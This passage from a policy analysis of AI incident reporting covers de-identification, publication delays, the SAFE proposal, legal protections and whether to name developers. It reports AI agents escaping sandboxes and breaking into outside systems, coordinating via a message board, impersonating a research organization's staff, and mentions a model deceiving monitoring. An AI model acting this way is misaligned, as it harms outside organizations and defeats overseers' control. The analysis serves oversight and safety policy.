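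The p-percent rule would block this version of the attack, because subtracting X's 2 incidents and Z's 1 from the total leaves zero. But if X could pose as two separate companies with one incident each, the total would appear to have three contributors and would pass. A k-anonymity rule that counted companies would fail for the same reason, unless staff had verified each company's identity.

A large developer would be taking a serious risk by lying to a government office under its own name. False reports might be easier to submit through California's channel for members of the public. But Cal OES doesn't have to review reports from the public, and its annual report covers only incidents it has reviewed. This is a good defense against false reports if the review includes checking that the incident happened. The need to check is also another reason to have companies file confidentially rather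 than anonymously, since staff can't verify a contributor they can't identify.

### What a total can teach

Totals are more useful to legislators than to engineers. In the example, 9 of the 12 incidents happened while developers were using models internally, so a legislator could reasonably conclude that rules covering only released models would miss most incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked for the summary for a similar reason. Under the earlier draft, only the Attorney General would have seen the incident reports, and committee staff worried that other decision-makers would overlook serious risks.

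Trends in the totals are harder to interpret. Suppose the total rises from 12 one year to 18 the next. If incidents happen independently and the underlying rate hasn't changed, the difference between two yearly totals of this size has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so chance alone could easily produce an increase of 6. The total may also have risen because developers ran more tests, noticed more failures or became more willing to report them.

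A rate, such as incidents per million hours of agent activity, would be more informative than a count. Every developer would have to report its hours, though, and rivals could use the combined figure to estimate each other's activity. The clearinghouse would therefore have to protect the data on hours the same way it protects the data on incidents.

An engineer can do very little with a total such as "8 break-ins". The useful part of the Hugging Face case was the sequence of events, from the disabled safety classifiers to the break-in. A category such as "broke into an outside system" records only the last event in that sequence and leaves out what OpenAI changed afterwards.

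A more detailed category could even mislead. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an incident can arise from how an agent's components interact, even when each works as expected. A form that makes the reporter choose one faulty component would record a fault that didn't exist. Statisticians could add a category for interactions, but an engineer would still need to know which components were involved and what happened between them.

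### Publishing a lesson without a number

The clearinghouse can give engineers something more useful by publishing a general lesson with no count attached. From the Hugging Face case, staff might have written:

> Before testing a model's hacking ability, assume it may find an unknown flaw in any software it can reach from the sandbox. Add a second barrier and monitor outgoing traffic.

This has no date, benchmark, victim or model, and no figure from which a rival could subtract its own incidents. Readers can't tell whether one developer had the problem or all four did. But unlike the totals, it includes a remedy.

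Staff could make the source harder to infer by also publishing lessons from academic research and from their own reviews of common practices. A new lesson then wouldn't prove that anyone had reported an incident. This would work only if they published such lessons regularly and told readers that the sources were mixed.

The main drawback is that readers can't judge the evidence. Before committing to a second barrier that may take weeks to build, an engineering manager will want to know whether one model escaped or ten did. The clearinghouse could ask outside reviewers to examine the reports confidentially and confirm that they support the advice. That would help, but the manager would still have to trust the reviewers without seeing the reports.

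A lesson can also be specific enough to identify a developer. Advice about an unusual memory feature might point to the only developer that offers it, and advice about sandboxes published a week after a rumored escape would lead readers to guess where the escape happened. Staff should therefore test the wording on informed readers, as they would test a de-identified report, and compare it with their tables. If a table showed one case of tampering in public use and that year's only lesson on monitoring was about a public product, many readers would connect the two.

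California's law seems to allow Cal OES to publish lessons from incidents, because it asks for "information" rather than statistics. A lesson drawn from several incidents with the same cause would fit the word "aggregated" fairly well, but one drawn from a single incident would fit less well. The ban on compromising a developer's cybersecurity might also require Cal OES to leave out an unfixed software flaw.

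In a year with very few incidents, the office could give the total as "fewer than five" and put most of its effort into the lessons. It would have to use the same wording when the total was zero, because otherwise "fewer than five" would reveal that there had been at least one incident. Legislators would then be unable to tell a year with no incidents from a year with four.

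## Delaying publication and limiting who can read the details

Once clearinghouse staff have a de-identified account or a lesson ready, they have to decide when to release it and to whom. Waiting can make identification less damaging for the developer, but doesn't reliably make it less likely.

### What delay protects

A year after an incident, the developer has probably fixed the flaw and may have retired the model, so customers have less reason to leave. Journalists are covering other stories, and an employee who filed the report may have changed jobs. Legal risk declines more slowly, because lawsuits and investigations can take years.

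Delaying publication can also make a developer easier to identify, because outsiders learn more in the meantime. Suppose a clearinghouse had received an anonymous report in July 2026 about agents that coordinated through a message board during a test. Few outsiders could then have linked that detail to a developer. On 18 August, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before they attacked Hugging Face. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, described hundreds of those agents using a message board. If the clearinghouse had published its report in October, readers who had seen this coverage would have thought of OpenAI.

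New information can also make a detail less revealing. Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many not yet public, and that some involved message boards. If several developers turn out to have had the same problem, the detail no longer identifies one of them.

Suppose identifying the developer immediately would cause 100 units of harm, and identifying it six months later would cause 40. If the chance of identification rises from 30% to 60% over those six months, the expected harm falls from 30 to 24, so waiting helps a little. If the chance rose above 75%, waiting would leave the developer worse off.

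### Annual, fixed and accumulated release

An annual report delays the publication of some incidents far more than others. California's report covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous edition. If the office reviews an incident on 4 January 2027, the information may not be published until 1 January 2028, 362 days later. An incident reviewed on 29 December 2027 would be published after three days, when it may still be in the news.

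A fixed delay treats every incident alike, but it can reveal when a report was received. If a clearinghouse always publishes 180 days after it receives a report, a reader who sees a record appear on 27 December can count back to 30 June and look for a model release or an outage that week. Publishing in quarterly batches, with every record at least 180 days old, hides the date better and adds at most about three months to the delay.

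Staff could also hold reports until several developers have filed similar ones. Suppose a category such as "tampered with monitoring" gets two reports a year, and staff release them only when three different developers have contributed. If each report is equally likely to come from any of six developers, it takes 1.2 more reports on average for a second developer to appear and another 1.5 for a third, so staff would hold the first report for about 16 months on average. The chance that it would still be unpublished after two years is one in five. If one developer files half the reports and the other five split the rest evenly, the average wait rises to about 23 months.

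When reports are held until a set is complete, the developer whose report completes the set gets no delay. Readers can also infer from the publication that someone has just filed, and if there was a rumor about a particular company the week before, they may suspect that company.

| Release rule | How long a report waits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | days to nearly a year | reports reviewed in December get almost no protection |
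| 180 days after filing | 180 days | the publication date reveals the filing date |
| Quarterly batches, each report at least 180 days old | 180 to about 270 days | a single report in a quiet quarter stands alone |
| Once three developers have reported | no time at all to several years | rare problems stay hidden longest |

Broader categories shorten the wait. Merging three categories of this size would cut the average wait from 16 months to a little over five. Collecting minor failures would also help, since there seem to be plenty of them. But Mills's tens of thousands of incidents involved models from only two companies, and more reports from those two would not satisfy a rule that requires three companies.

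Letting reports accumulate before publication therefore works best with a minimum and a maximum wait. Staff could hold each account for at least 90 days, so that the last developer to file gets some protection. If too few developers have reported after a year, staff could withhold the account but make sure the lesson is public.

### What other developers lose by waiting

OpenAI's best model in the ExploitGym results published in May 2026 was GPT-5.5. By mid-July, OpenAI's escaped agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A 180-day delay would have held back a lesson from that attack until mid-January 2027.

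Anthropic could have used it well before then. Mills reported that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in adversarial tests that it could complete only by leaving. A developer running such tests needs to know how other sandboxes have failed.

The events of July also suggest that an early warning prompts other developers to look for the same problem. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on 21 July. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Flores wrote in his comment on CircleID that Anthropic hadn't been looking at its own logs until OpenAI's disclosure. If he is right, a six-month delay at OpenAI could have left Anthropic unaware of its own incidents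 for months.

Three warnings shouldn't wait for publication. An organization that an agent has broken into needs to know what the agent accessed and which passwords to replace. The maker of any software that the agent exploited needs a description of the flaw. Other developers running similar tests need to know which barrier failed. Of these recipients, only the attacked organization has a strong claim to know whose agent it was.

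In computer security, such warnings follow a routine. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then publishes after a deadline. The deadlines are getting shorter. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut its delay for serious flaws that its models find in other organizations' software from 90 days to 30, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*.

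This routine assumes that someone can fix the flaw. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), pointed out that there may be no patch to issue when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have had. Similarly, the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an AI evaluator, counts a problem as a "security vulnerability" only if it has a specific, feasible technical fix, and most of the problems Transluce finds in models count as "behavioral flaws" instead. A clearinghouse that promised to publish after the fix might therefore never publish some of its most useful reports, so it should also set a publication date.

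### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The draft proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would set deadlines for each stage, from the first warning to publication. Companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Hugging Face, Nvidia and Cisco, wrote the draft, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on 4 August.

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system accessed another organization's system without authorization, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorized. They would also have to report certain near misses. A developer would have to report even if it believed its agent was attacking a simulation, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. The deadlines below come from Axios, except the customer deadline,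 which comes from Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| as soon as possible | notify affected organizations |
| 72 hours | notify customers whose data has credibly been exposed |
| 4 business days | send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | provide an update on the remedy |

OpenAI would have met the 30-day deadline in July, since it disclosed the attack a day after it and Hugging Face had traced it. Google took nearly two months to acknowledge that Gemini had hacked three companies, so it would have missed the deadline unless an exception applied. Cybersecurity Dive reported that publication would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and these exceptions could cover almost any serious incident.

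The draft's rules on identity are minimal. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a commentary on the draft, describes de-identification as a design principle that SAFE has yet to put into practice. SAFE also offers no legal safe harbor. Removing names from SAFE's own findings would do little to hide the identity of a company that had published a signed report on day 30, because readers could compare the two.

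The advice SAFE hopes to produce is much easier to publish without exposing anyone. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the draft's possible recommendations for agents that reach real systems by mistake include blocking outgoing network traffic unless someone has approved it, listing permitted targets, and stopping the agent automatically when its permissions are unclear. None of these measures points to a particular developer.

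SAFE was still a proposal in early September 2026. The Open Secure AI Alliance had just moved under the Linux Foundation's governance, and its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed SAFE as the current request for comments. The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, but SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hadn't joined. Those are the three developers whose models were involved in the escapes and intrusions of 2026, so SAFE would not have required them to submit the reports that inspired it.

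Accascina objects that no public body would do NASA's job, and he also worries that the lessons will stay inside the alliance. He argues that reports should be confidential and lessons public by default, with any exceptions "narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited". The company involved could correct errors and point out concrete dangers, but it wouldn't be the only judge of whether publication was safe. Otherwise, he thinks, embarrassment and commercial inconvenience could come to count as safety risks. He also argues that many people outside any such alliance build AI, and that their repeated mistakes will eventually put its members at risk too.

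His default is good, and the time limit is probably its most useful part. For example, staff might withhold the name of an exploited program until its maker releases a fix or until 1 June, whichever comes first, and record the reason. Anyone who wanted to withhold it longer would have to justify that again.

Publishing a lesson doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it. Flores gives the example of ROME, an agent that escaped during training at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team included the escape as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and Flores wrote that the media didn't pick it up for months. Developers who could use such a lesson need to receive it directly.

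### Giving different readers different versions

Under restricted circulation, a few officials see the full report, other developers get the technical lessons, and the public gets a summary. Kolt and colleagues divide information in much the same way. Someone also has to work out which developers a problem affects. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommended a central organization for this. Zhu and colleagues explain that one is needed because flaws often carry over from one company's system to another's, but the person who finds a flaw currently has to report it to each company separately.

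Restricting access leaves fewer people who can leak a report, but those who still see it are the most likely to recognize the source.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs a closed group for sharing information. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the pilot has six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

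- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model;
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking or at acting autonomously.

A member that receives a nameless report can rule itself out, which leaves five possible sources. A sample jailbreak may narrow the list further, because the recipient can try it on the other members' public models. With so few members, staff should assume that recipients will often guess the source.

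The agreement also limits how members may use shared information, which protects a developer even after another member correctly guesses its identity. Members may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards or testing models. A member that recognized OpenAI in a report could fix its own sandbox but wouldn't be allowed to use the failure in a sales pitch. This limit is hard to enforce because an engineer who has learned how a rival's system works can't forget it when designing a product.

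The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that these helped them improve their systems. It gives no figures, and the Forum is assessing its own program. The arrangement isn't an incident-reporting system, though a sandbox escape might qualify as evidence of a dangerous capability. The Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it isn't involved in mandatory incident reporting.

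The pilot also doesn't reach every frontier developer. xAI signed the White House accord but isn't among the six participants, although the Forum plans to extend the pilot to other frontier companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were outside SAFE's alliance in August, so a clearinghouse that relied on either group alone would miss someone who needed the warning.

### A release schedule for one incident

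Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that its agent has escaped from a sandbox through an unknown software flaw and broken into another company's database. The schedule below uses SAFE's four-day, 30-day and 90-day deadlines but replaces the developer's public report with a lesson published without names. Any legal deadlines for telling governments would apply separately.

| Date | Who | What they see | Why then |
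|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | the company that was attacked | the developer's name, what the agent reached, which passwords to replace | it can limit the damage |
| 1 March | the software's maker | the flaw, without the developer's name | it can start on a fix |
| 5 March | three named clearinghouse staff | an initial report that names the developer but may leave the cause blank | they can ask questions and make sure the developer keeps its logs |
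| 8 March | safety teams at other frontier developers | a one-paragraph warning to check their sandboxes for a similar way out | they may be running the same kind of test that week |
| 31 March | the same three staff | the sequence of events, the logs and the probable cause | the developer has had 30 days to investigate |
| 15 April | the other developers | a technical lesson and a test to run on their own sandboxes | the software's maker has had 45 days to fix the flaw |
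| 3 May | everyone | the general lesson, in a monthly bulletin that also draws on other sources | the flaw should be fixed, and smaller developers need the lesson too |
| 30 May | the three staff | evidence that the remedy works | they can correct the lesson if it doesn't |

The Frontier Model Forum warns that rushed deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the company has finished its analysis. The Forum represents companies that would have to meet such deadlines, but its point is sound, so the initial report can leave the cause blank. Hugging Face's first account of the attack on it was useful even though the company didn't know whose model was responsible.

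The developer is easiest to identify on 8 March, when a few well-informed rivals learn that a developer's sandbox has just failed. Staff could make the timing less revealing by waiting a month, but a second developer might have the same accident in the meantime. Here, warning others should probably take priority over anonymity, so the warning leaves out the model, date and victim.

The schedule doesn't include a public account of the incident itself. Staff could withhold this account until three developers have reported something similar. They could review the decision every six months and give a written reason for anything they continue to withhold.

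Staff would also need a rule for leaks. If the company that was attacked named the developer on 10 March, hiding the name would no longer protect anyone. Staff could then send the technical lesson to other developers immediately, withholding only the software flaw until the software's maker had fixed it.

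## Legal protection for identifiable reports, and the case for naming companies

The law can limit how readers use an incident report, even when they can work out which developer it describes. Offshore oil companies already rely on this kind of protection when an unusual spill makes them recognizable. Because there are only about six frontier developers, legal limits may protect them more than removing their names would. But there is also a serious case for publishing the names.

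### Four kinds of legal protection

Suppose a developer reports that an AI agent escaped its sandbox and hacked another company, and the report includes the sentence "Engineers had turned off the outgoing traffic filter to save time." A journalist would want to print that sentence, the hacked company would want to show it to a jury, and a regulator might base a fine on it. Lawmakers need a different rule to prevent each of these uses.

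| Protection | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records requests | a journalist or rival getting the report from the agency under open-government law | officials sharing it with each other, or a court ordering someone to produce it |
| Protection from use in lawsuits | a plaintiff demanding the report or showing it to a jury | a plaintiff proving the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses |
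| Limit on regulatory use | an agency basing a fine or an order on the report | an agency building a case from other evidence |
| Safe harbor | certain penalties or claims, if the company meets set conditions | anything outside those conditions |

A ban on using the report doesn't protect the facts in it. The hacked company's lawyers could still question the engineers under oath and ask for the filter's settings history. A safe harbor can go further, because it can cancel a penalty no matter how the authorities learned of the incident.

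People use "safe harbor" for promises that vary widely in scope. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". That would help a developer if a customer sued it for sending confidential logs to the government, but not necessarily if the hacked company sued it over the break-in. For voluntary schemes, they also suggest an incentive that doesn't require immunity. Developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages, as long as they took part in good faith.

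### What California's law protects

The one clear protection in AGORA's copy of SB 53 is that incident reports sent to Cal OES are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The exemption also covers developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may still send incident reports to the same recipients as employees' reports, including the Governor and the federal government. They must first consider the same risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but they don't have to withhold a report that raises them. Nor do they have to consider whether a recipient will use the report against the developer, and the reporting section doesn't limit what recipients may do with it. A report could therefore reach the Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in November 2026. A copy held by the federal government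 would fall under federal records law, so the developer would have to rely on federal exemptions such as the one for trade secrets.

The reporting section has no provision on lawsuits or subpoenas. The exemption stops the public from requesting the state's copy, but doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own. If a plaintiff subpoenaed Cal OES instead, the office could invoke California's general privilege for information that officials receive in confidence, and a judge would weigh the need for secrecy against the plaintiff's need for the report. Courts might protect some reports this way, but a developer's lawyers can't count on it when they draft one. The form requires only a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and a cautious lawyer will probably keep it very short.

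Cal OES must also restrict access to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. That rule appears in the part of the law on risk summaries, so it may not cover a report of an incident during internal use.

A developer's protections could change if it reported elsewhere, because the public-records exemption covers only incident reports submitted to Cal OES. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter, and developers could then comply with that instead.

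Developers also have reason to be cautious in New York. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) say the state's new agency, DIGIT, is responsible for both monitoring incidents and enforcing the law. They argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

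### What the federal cyberattack law would add

Congress offered more protection in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. It will require organizations in 16 sectors, such as hospitals and communications providers, to report cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports one security executive's estimate that the law will cover about 316,000 organizations.

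CIRCIA will shield reports from federal freedom-of-information requests and from use as evidence in enforcement actions, unless the company waives those protections. The statute also keeps a report, and any documents written solely to prepare it, out of evidence and discovery in lawsuits.

| Question | California, SB 53 | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Can a journalist get the report through a records request? | no | no |
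| Can a plaintiff use the report in court? | the reporting section has no rule on this | no |
| Can a regulator use the report as evidence in an enforcement case? | the reporting section has no rule on this | generally no |
| Can they use the company's ordinary logs? | yes | yes |
| Does filing excuse the incident? | no | no |

The same executive told Poireault that the protection doesn't cover the underlying incident or a response the government compels by subpoena. Companies therefore gain protection by reporting on time instead of waiting for CISA to demand the information. An AI law could easily copy this incentive.

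The option to waive protection also matters because people disagree about whether reporting helps or hurts a company in court. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that reporting could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, argued that reporting reduces that risk, because a company that reports incidents and learns from others' reports can document that it acted reasonably. Either could be right, depending on what the report contains. With a waiver, a company could show the jury a report of its quick response and keep out one showing that it had ignored a warning. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a company that waives protection for one report to waive it for every report on the same incident.

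CIRCIA's reporting duties are not yet in force. CISA published draft rules in April 2024, then missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and a target of May 2026. It has since sent the final rule to the White House budget office, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026.

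Even if the law were in force, it would do little to protect a developer whose agent attacks someone else. If an agent broke into a bank, the bank would file the report and get the protection.

An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that share information about cyber threats with one another and the government. A stopgap measure extends it only until 11 December 2026, and banks and utilities want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Companies deciding in early December whether to join an information-sharing scheme can't be sure this protection will exist in January. An AI reporting law should at least guarantee that reports keep their protection if that law itself later expires.

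### GovAI's safe-harbor pilot

GovAI's brief of 18 September 2026 recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting. Protection would thus depend mainly on speed and candor. A deadline is enough to check whether a company reported early, but judging whether it was candid requires evidence from outside the report.

Some of the brief's other recommendations could supply that evidence. GovAI calls for rules on which data developers must preserve, independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and follow-up to make sure developers fix what failed. It lists these separately from the safe harbor, but a pilot could make them conditions of protection. A developer would then lose its protection if investigators found that its report didn't match its logs, or if it never made the promised fix.

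GovAI would also make near-miss reports mandatory. Developers would then have to file with or without a safe harbor, so its purpose would become rewarding a full account over a minimal one.

With so few developers, the agency would struggle to tell whether a pilot had worked. Suppose reports rose from 6 in the year before to 12 in the pilot year. Even if the safe harbor made no difference and the 18 reports were spread at random over the two years, at least 12 would fall in the pilot year about 12% of the time. The agency could learn more from the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it, and from how many follow-up questions each report needed.

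The obvious objection to any safe harbor is that it could excuse a serious failure. If an agent destroys a hospital's records, the hospital shouldn't lose its right to compensation because the developer reported the incident on time. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), raised a related concern in EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published on 13 November 2026. He criticized a Senate bill on telecommunications security that would limit technology firms' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them, calling it dangerous at a time when AI systems are finding software flaws faster than ever. An incident-reporting law could be much narrower than that bill, but companies would have the same incentive to seek broad immunity.

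Lawmakers could answer this objection by protecting only prompt reports of inadvertent near misses. A near miss hurts nobody, so no victim loses a claim, and the government gives up only its own power to punish. Lawmakers could define "prompt" by setting a deadline counted from discovery, like the 10 days pilots get.

"Inadvertent" is much harder to define for a company than for a pilot. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If so, the escapes were unintended, but somebody may have chosen to skip the usual precautions. A safe harbor for any unintended escape would cover nearly all of them, since no developer wants its model to get out. Excluding every escape that involved a skipped precaution would leave very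 little protected, and developers wouldn't know in advance whether they qualified.

A workable compromise would protect a developer the first time a type of failure occurs, and withdraw protection if the same failure recurs after the clearinghouse has circulated the lesson. Developers could check whether a report would be protected before filing it, and they would have a reason to read the lessons.

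The law would also need to define a near miss precisely. Anthropic's visa applications, for example, might qualify for immunity under a harm-based definition but not under the federal one.

### The case for naming the company

Some customers can't protect themselves unless a report names the company. Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to manage its appointments, and a bulletin warns that an unnamed model has been deleting records it couldn't reconcile. Staff can't tell whether the warning applies to their system, and the safe choice would be to suspend any model that might be the one described. The developer could warn its customers privately, but a warning to millions of users is effectively public. Many users also buy a model through another company's product or run a downloaded copy, and Matias and Zhang note that developers have trouble observing incidents when others run their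 models.

Outside researchers who want to reproduce a failure need to know which exact version of the model to test, and whether a later version still has the problem. The description "a highly capable model" could refer to several releases from each developer, with different training and safeguards.

Naming companies can also reward the careful ones. If a clearinghouse reports a serious failure at one of six developers without saying which, a customer with no other information would give each about a 17% chance of being responsible. The five that had no failure share the blame, and the one that did escapes most of it. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, similarly told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one caused. He compared this with aviation, where customers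 trust flying because the government collects accident data and knows how safe it is per mile. An industry-wide rate would reassure customers about AI in general, but they would need a rate for each developer to distinguish between them.

California's legislature claimed in SB 53's findings that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Developers can't compete on safety records that customers never see. California's annual report won't help because it won't show which models pose a threat, as CalMatters pointed out. That criticism is strongest for models on sale, since the public can do less with the name of a model that its developer has withdrawn or never released.

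The best-known evidence that reporting duties reduce harm comes from data breaches. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2022), the legal scholar Aniket Kesari compared American states as they adopted different notification laws. Identity-theft complaints fell by about 10% where companies had to notify state regulators, such as the attorney general. The basic duty to tell affected consumers had only a small effect.

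This is only indirect evidence for naming companies publicly. Companies in the study identified themselves to an official, who may or may not have published the notice. The drop could have come from publicity or from companies tightening their security because they expected an investigation. Breaches are also far more common than frontier AI incidents, and complaints are an imperfect measure of theft. The result is better evidence for giving a regulator the company's name than for publishing it.

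### The case against naming

Naming companies would probably reduce voluntary reports. The survey evidence on fear of exposure suggests this, as does Wei and Heim's warning about fines. Few AI companies regularly report incidents even now; a Stanford group that tracks transparency found that only three of the 13 it studied did, according to CalMatters.

Naming companies could make the reports they still file less informative. An engineer writing a confidential report might record that three colleagues had warned about the sandbox. If the company expected the report to be published under its name, its lawyers would probably remove that sentence, although it may be the most useful one for another developer. A legal duty can make a company file a report, but it cannot easily make the company include details that nobody knows to ask about.

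Public AI incident databases, which usually name companies, show what a record can look like without the companies' help. Wei and Heim found that these databases lack support from the people whose cooperation they need, and often lack the information needed to learn from incidents. Naming companies isn't the only cause, since the databases also depend on submissions from the public.

Naming companies can also hurt the ones that look hardest for problems. Suppose developers A and B each have 20 incidents a year. A's monitoring catches 80% of them and B's catches 25%, so A reports 16 and B reports 5. In a published table, A would look more than three times as dangerous as B despite having the same number of incidents, and it could improve its public record by monitoring less.

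Publishing how much each company monitors would help readers interpret the figures, but companies could exaggerate that too. A safer approach is to name companies mainly for incidents that affect outsiders. A developer can't count on hiding a break-in at another company by monitoring less, because the victim may find it.

### The named disclosures of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their agents' break-ins under their own names, which seems to weaken the claim that companies need anonymity. But each company's decision to publish may have depended on how likely it was to be found out.

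Suppose a developer loses 10 units if it discloses an incident under its own name, and 30 if someone else exposes the incident first. Disclosing is then better for the developer only when the chance of exposure is above one in three. If the chance is 90%, staying silent loses it 27 units on average, but if the chance is 10%, it loses only 3.

When OpenAI came forward in July, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so exposure was very likely. An escape attempt that a developer blocks on its own servers may have almost no chance of becoming public. If confidentiality and a safe harbor reduced the harm to the developer of reporting from 10 units to 2, the developer would gain from reporting whenever the chance of exposure was above about 7%.

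The same reasoning fits a smaller case from October. Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated its staff. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), both organizations published accounts on the same day, although no regulator required it. Trajectory described a lapse in its own oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely attributes this openness to the certainty that the other party would publish, but he concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organizations had reputational reasons to be open.

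Anthropic's October disclosure is harder to explain this way. The State Department had processed none of the visa applications, and it isn't clear that anyone outside Anthropic would have traced them. The company may have expected exposure, or thought disclosure was right or would earn trust. Evidently, some developers will sometimes report under their own names without being forced to.

It is unknown how often companies report incidents under their own names, because only published incidents are visible. Fischer and Presta write that companies now decide how, when and what to report. Some disclosures came only after independent researchers had found the incident, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). A dozen signed accounts could represent nearly all serious incidents or a small fraction of them.

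A clearinghouse could estimate the fraction of incidents that developers disclose by checking how many of the incidents outsiders find had already been disclosed. If researchers independently discovered 10 escapes, and developers had already disclosed 4 of them, that would suggest a disclosure rate of about 40%. The true rate would probably be lower, because developers have more reason to disclose incidents that outsiders can find.

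The 2026 disclosures therefore weaken the case against naming companies, but mainly for incidents with an outside victim. They are little help in predicting whether developers would report internal near misses under their own names.

### When to publish the name

Whether to name a company depends mostly on how serious the incident was and whether the company had to report it. A company is legally required to file a mandatory report even if it will be named, though it may be less candid. For voluntary reports, the clearinghouse also has to keep any promise it made when the company filed.

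The table below assumes that the receiving agency always knows the company's name, and that customers learn the product's name whenever they need to act.

| What happened | Mandatory report | Voluntary report |
|---|---|---|
| Death, serious injury or very large damage | Name the company and model once investigators confirm the facts. Keep the report out of lawsuits, but give no immunity for the incident. | Do the same, and tell companies so before they file. A regulator can reduce a fine for prompt reporting. |
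| Limited harm to an outside organization, such as a break-in | Name the company and model once the victim has secured its systems. The victim keeps its right to sue. | Name them after an agreed delay, such as 90 days. Bar regulators from using the report as evidence, but let the victim sue. |
| Serious near miss, such as a model deceiving its developer's monitoring | Withhold the name from the public if the model is only in internal use. Name a model on public sale if the problem remains unfixed. Offer a safe harbor for a prompt, complete report. | Withhold the name and publish the lesson. Offer the same safe harbor, and withdraw it if the failure recurs. |
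| Minor near miss, such as a blocked escape attempt | Publish only totals and lessons. Don't fine companies for the number they find. | Do the same, and keep the form short. |

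## Removing personal details from user conversations and agent logs

An incident report should protect the people whose words and data appear in it, whether or not it names the company. Most of their words and data are in the transcript, meaning the stored text of a user's conversation with a model or the log of an AI agent's actions.

### Why reports include transcripts

A summary might read "an agent deleted a customer's files". Only the transcript shows whether the customer had asked for that, what the agent did first, and whether it told the truth afterwards. With the transcript, the developer can also replay the same request on a corrected model to check that the fix works.

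Investigators need more than the conversation to work out what an agent did. Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to keep the agent's messages, memory, tool use and written reasoning, everything it read, and a record of whose permissions it was using. What the agent read matters because attackers can hide instructions in a web page or document, and that text may be gone from the agent's working context by the time anyone investigates.

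Full records also create a risk. The same experts warn that someone might attack a company that must report incidents just so the report will disclose its confidential information.

### Whose details the records hold

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and relationships because the details improve the answers. They also paste in work emails, contracts and code, which sometimes contain a password or an access token (a string that lets software log in to a service).

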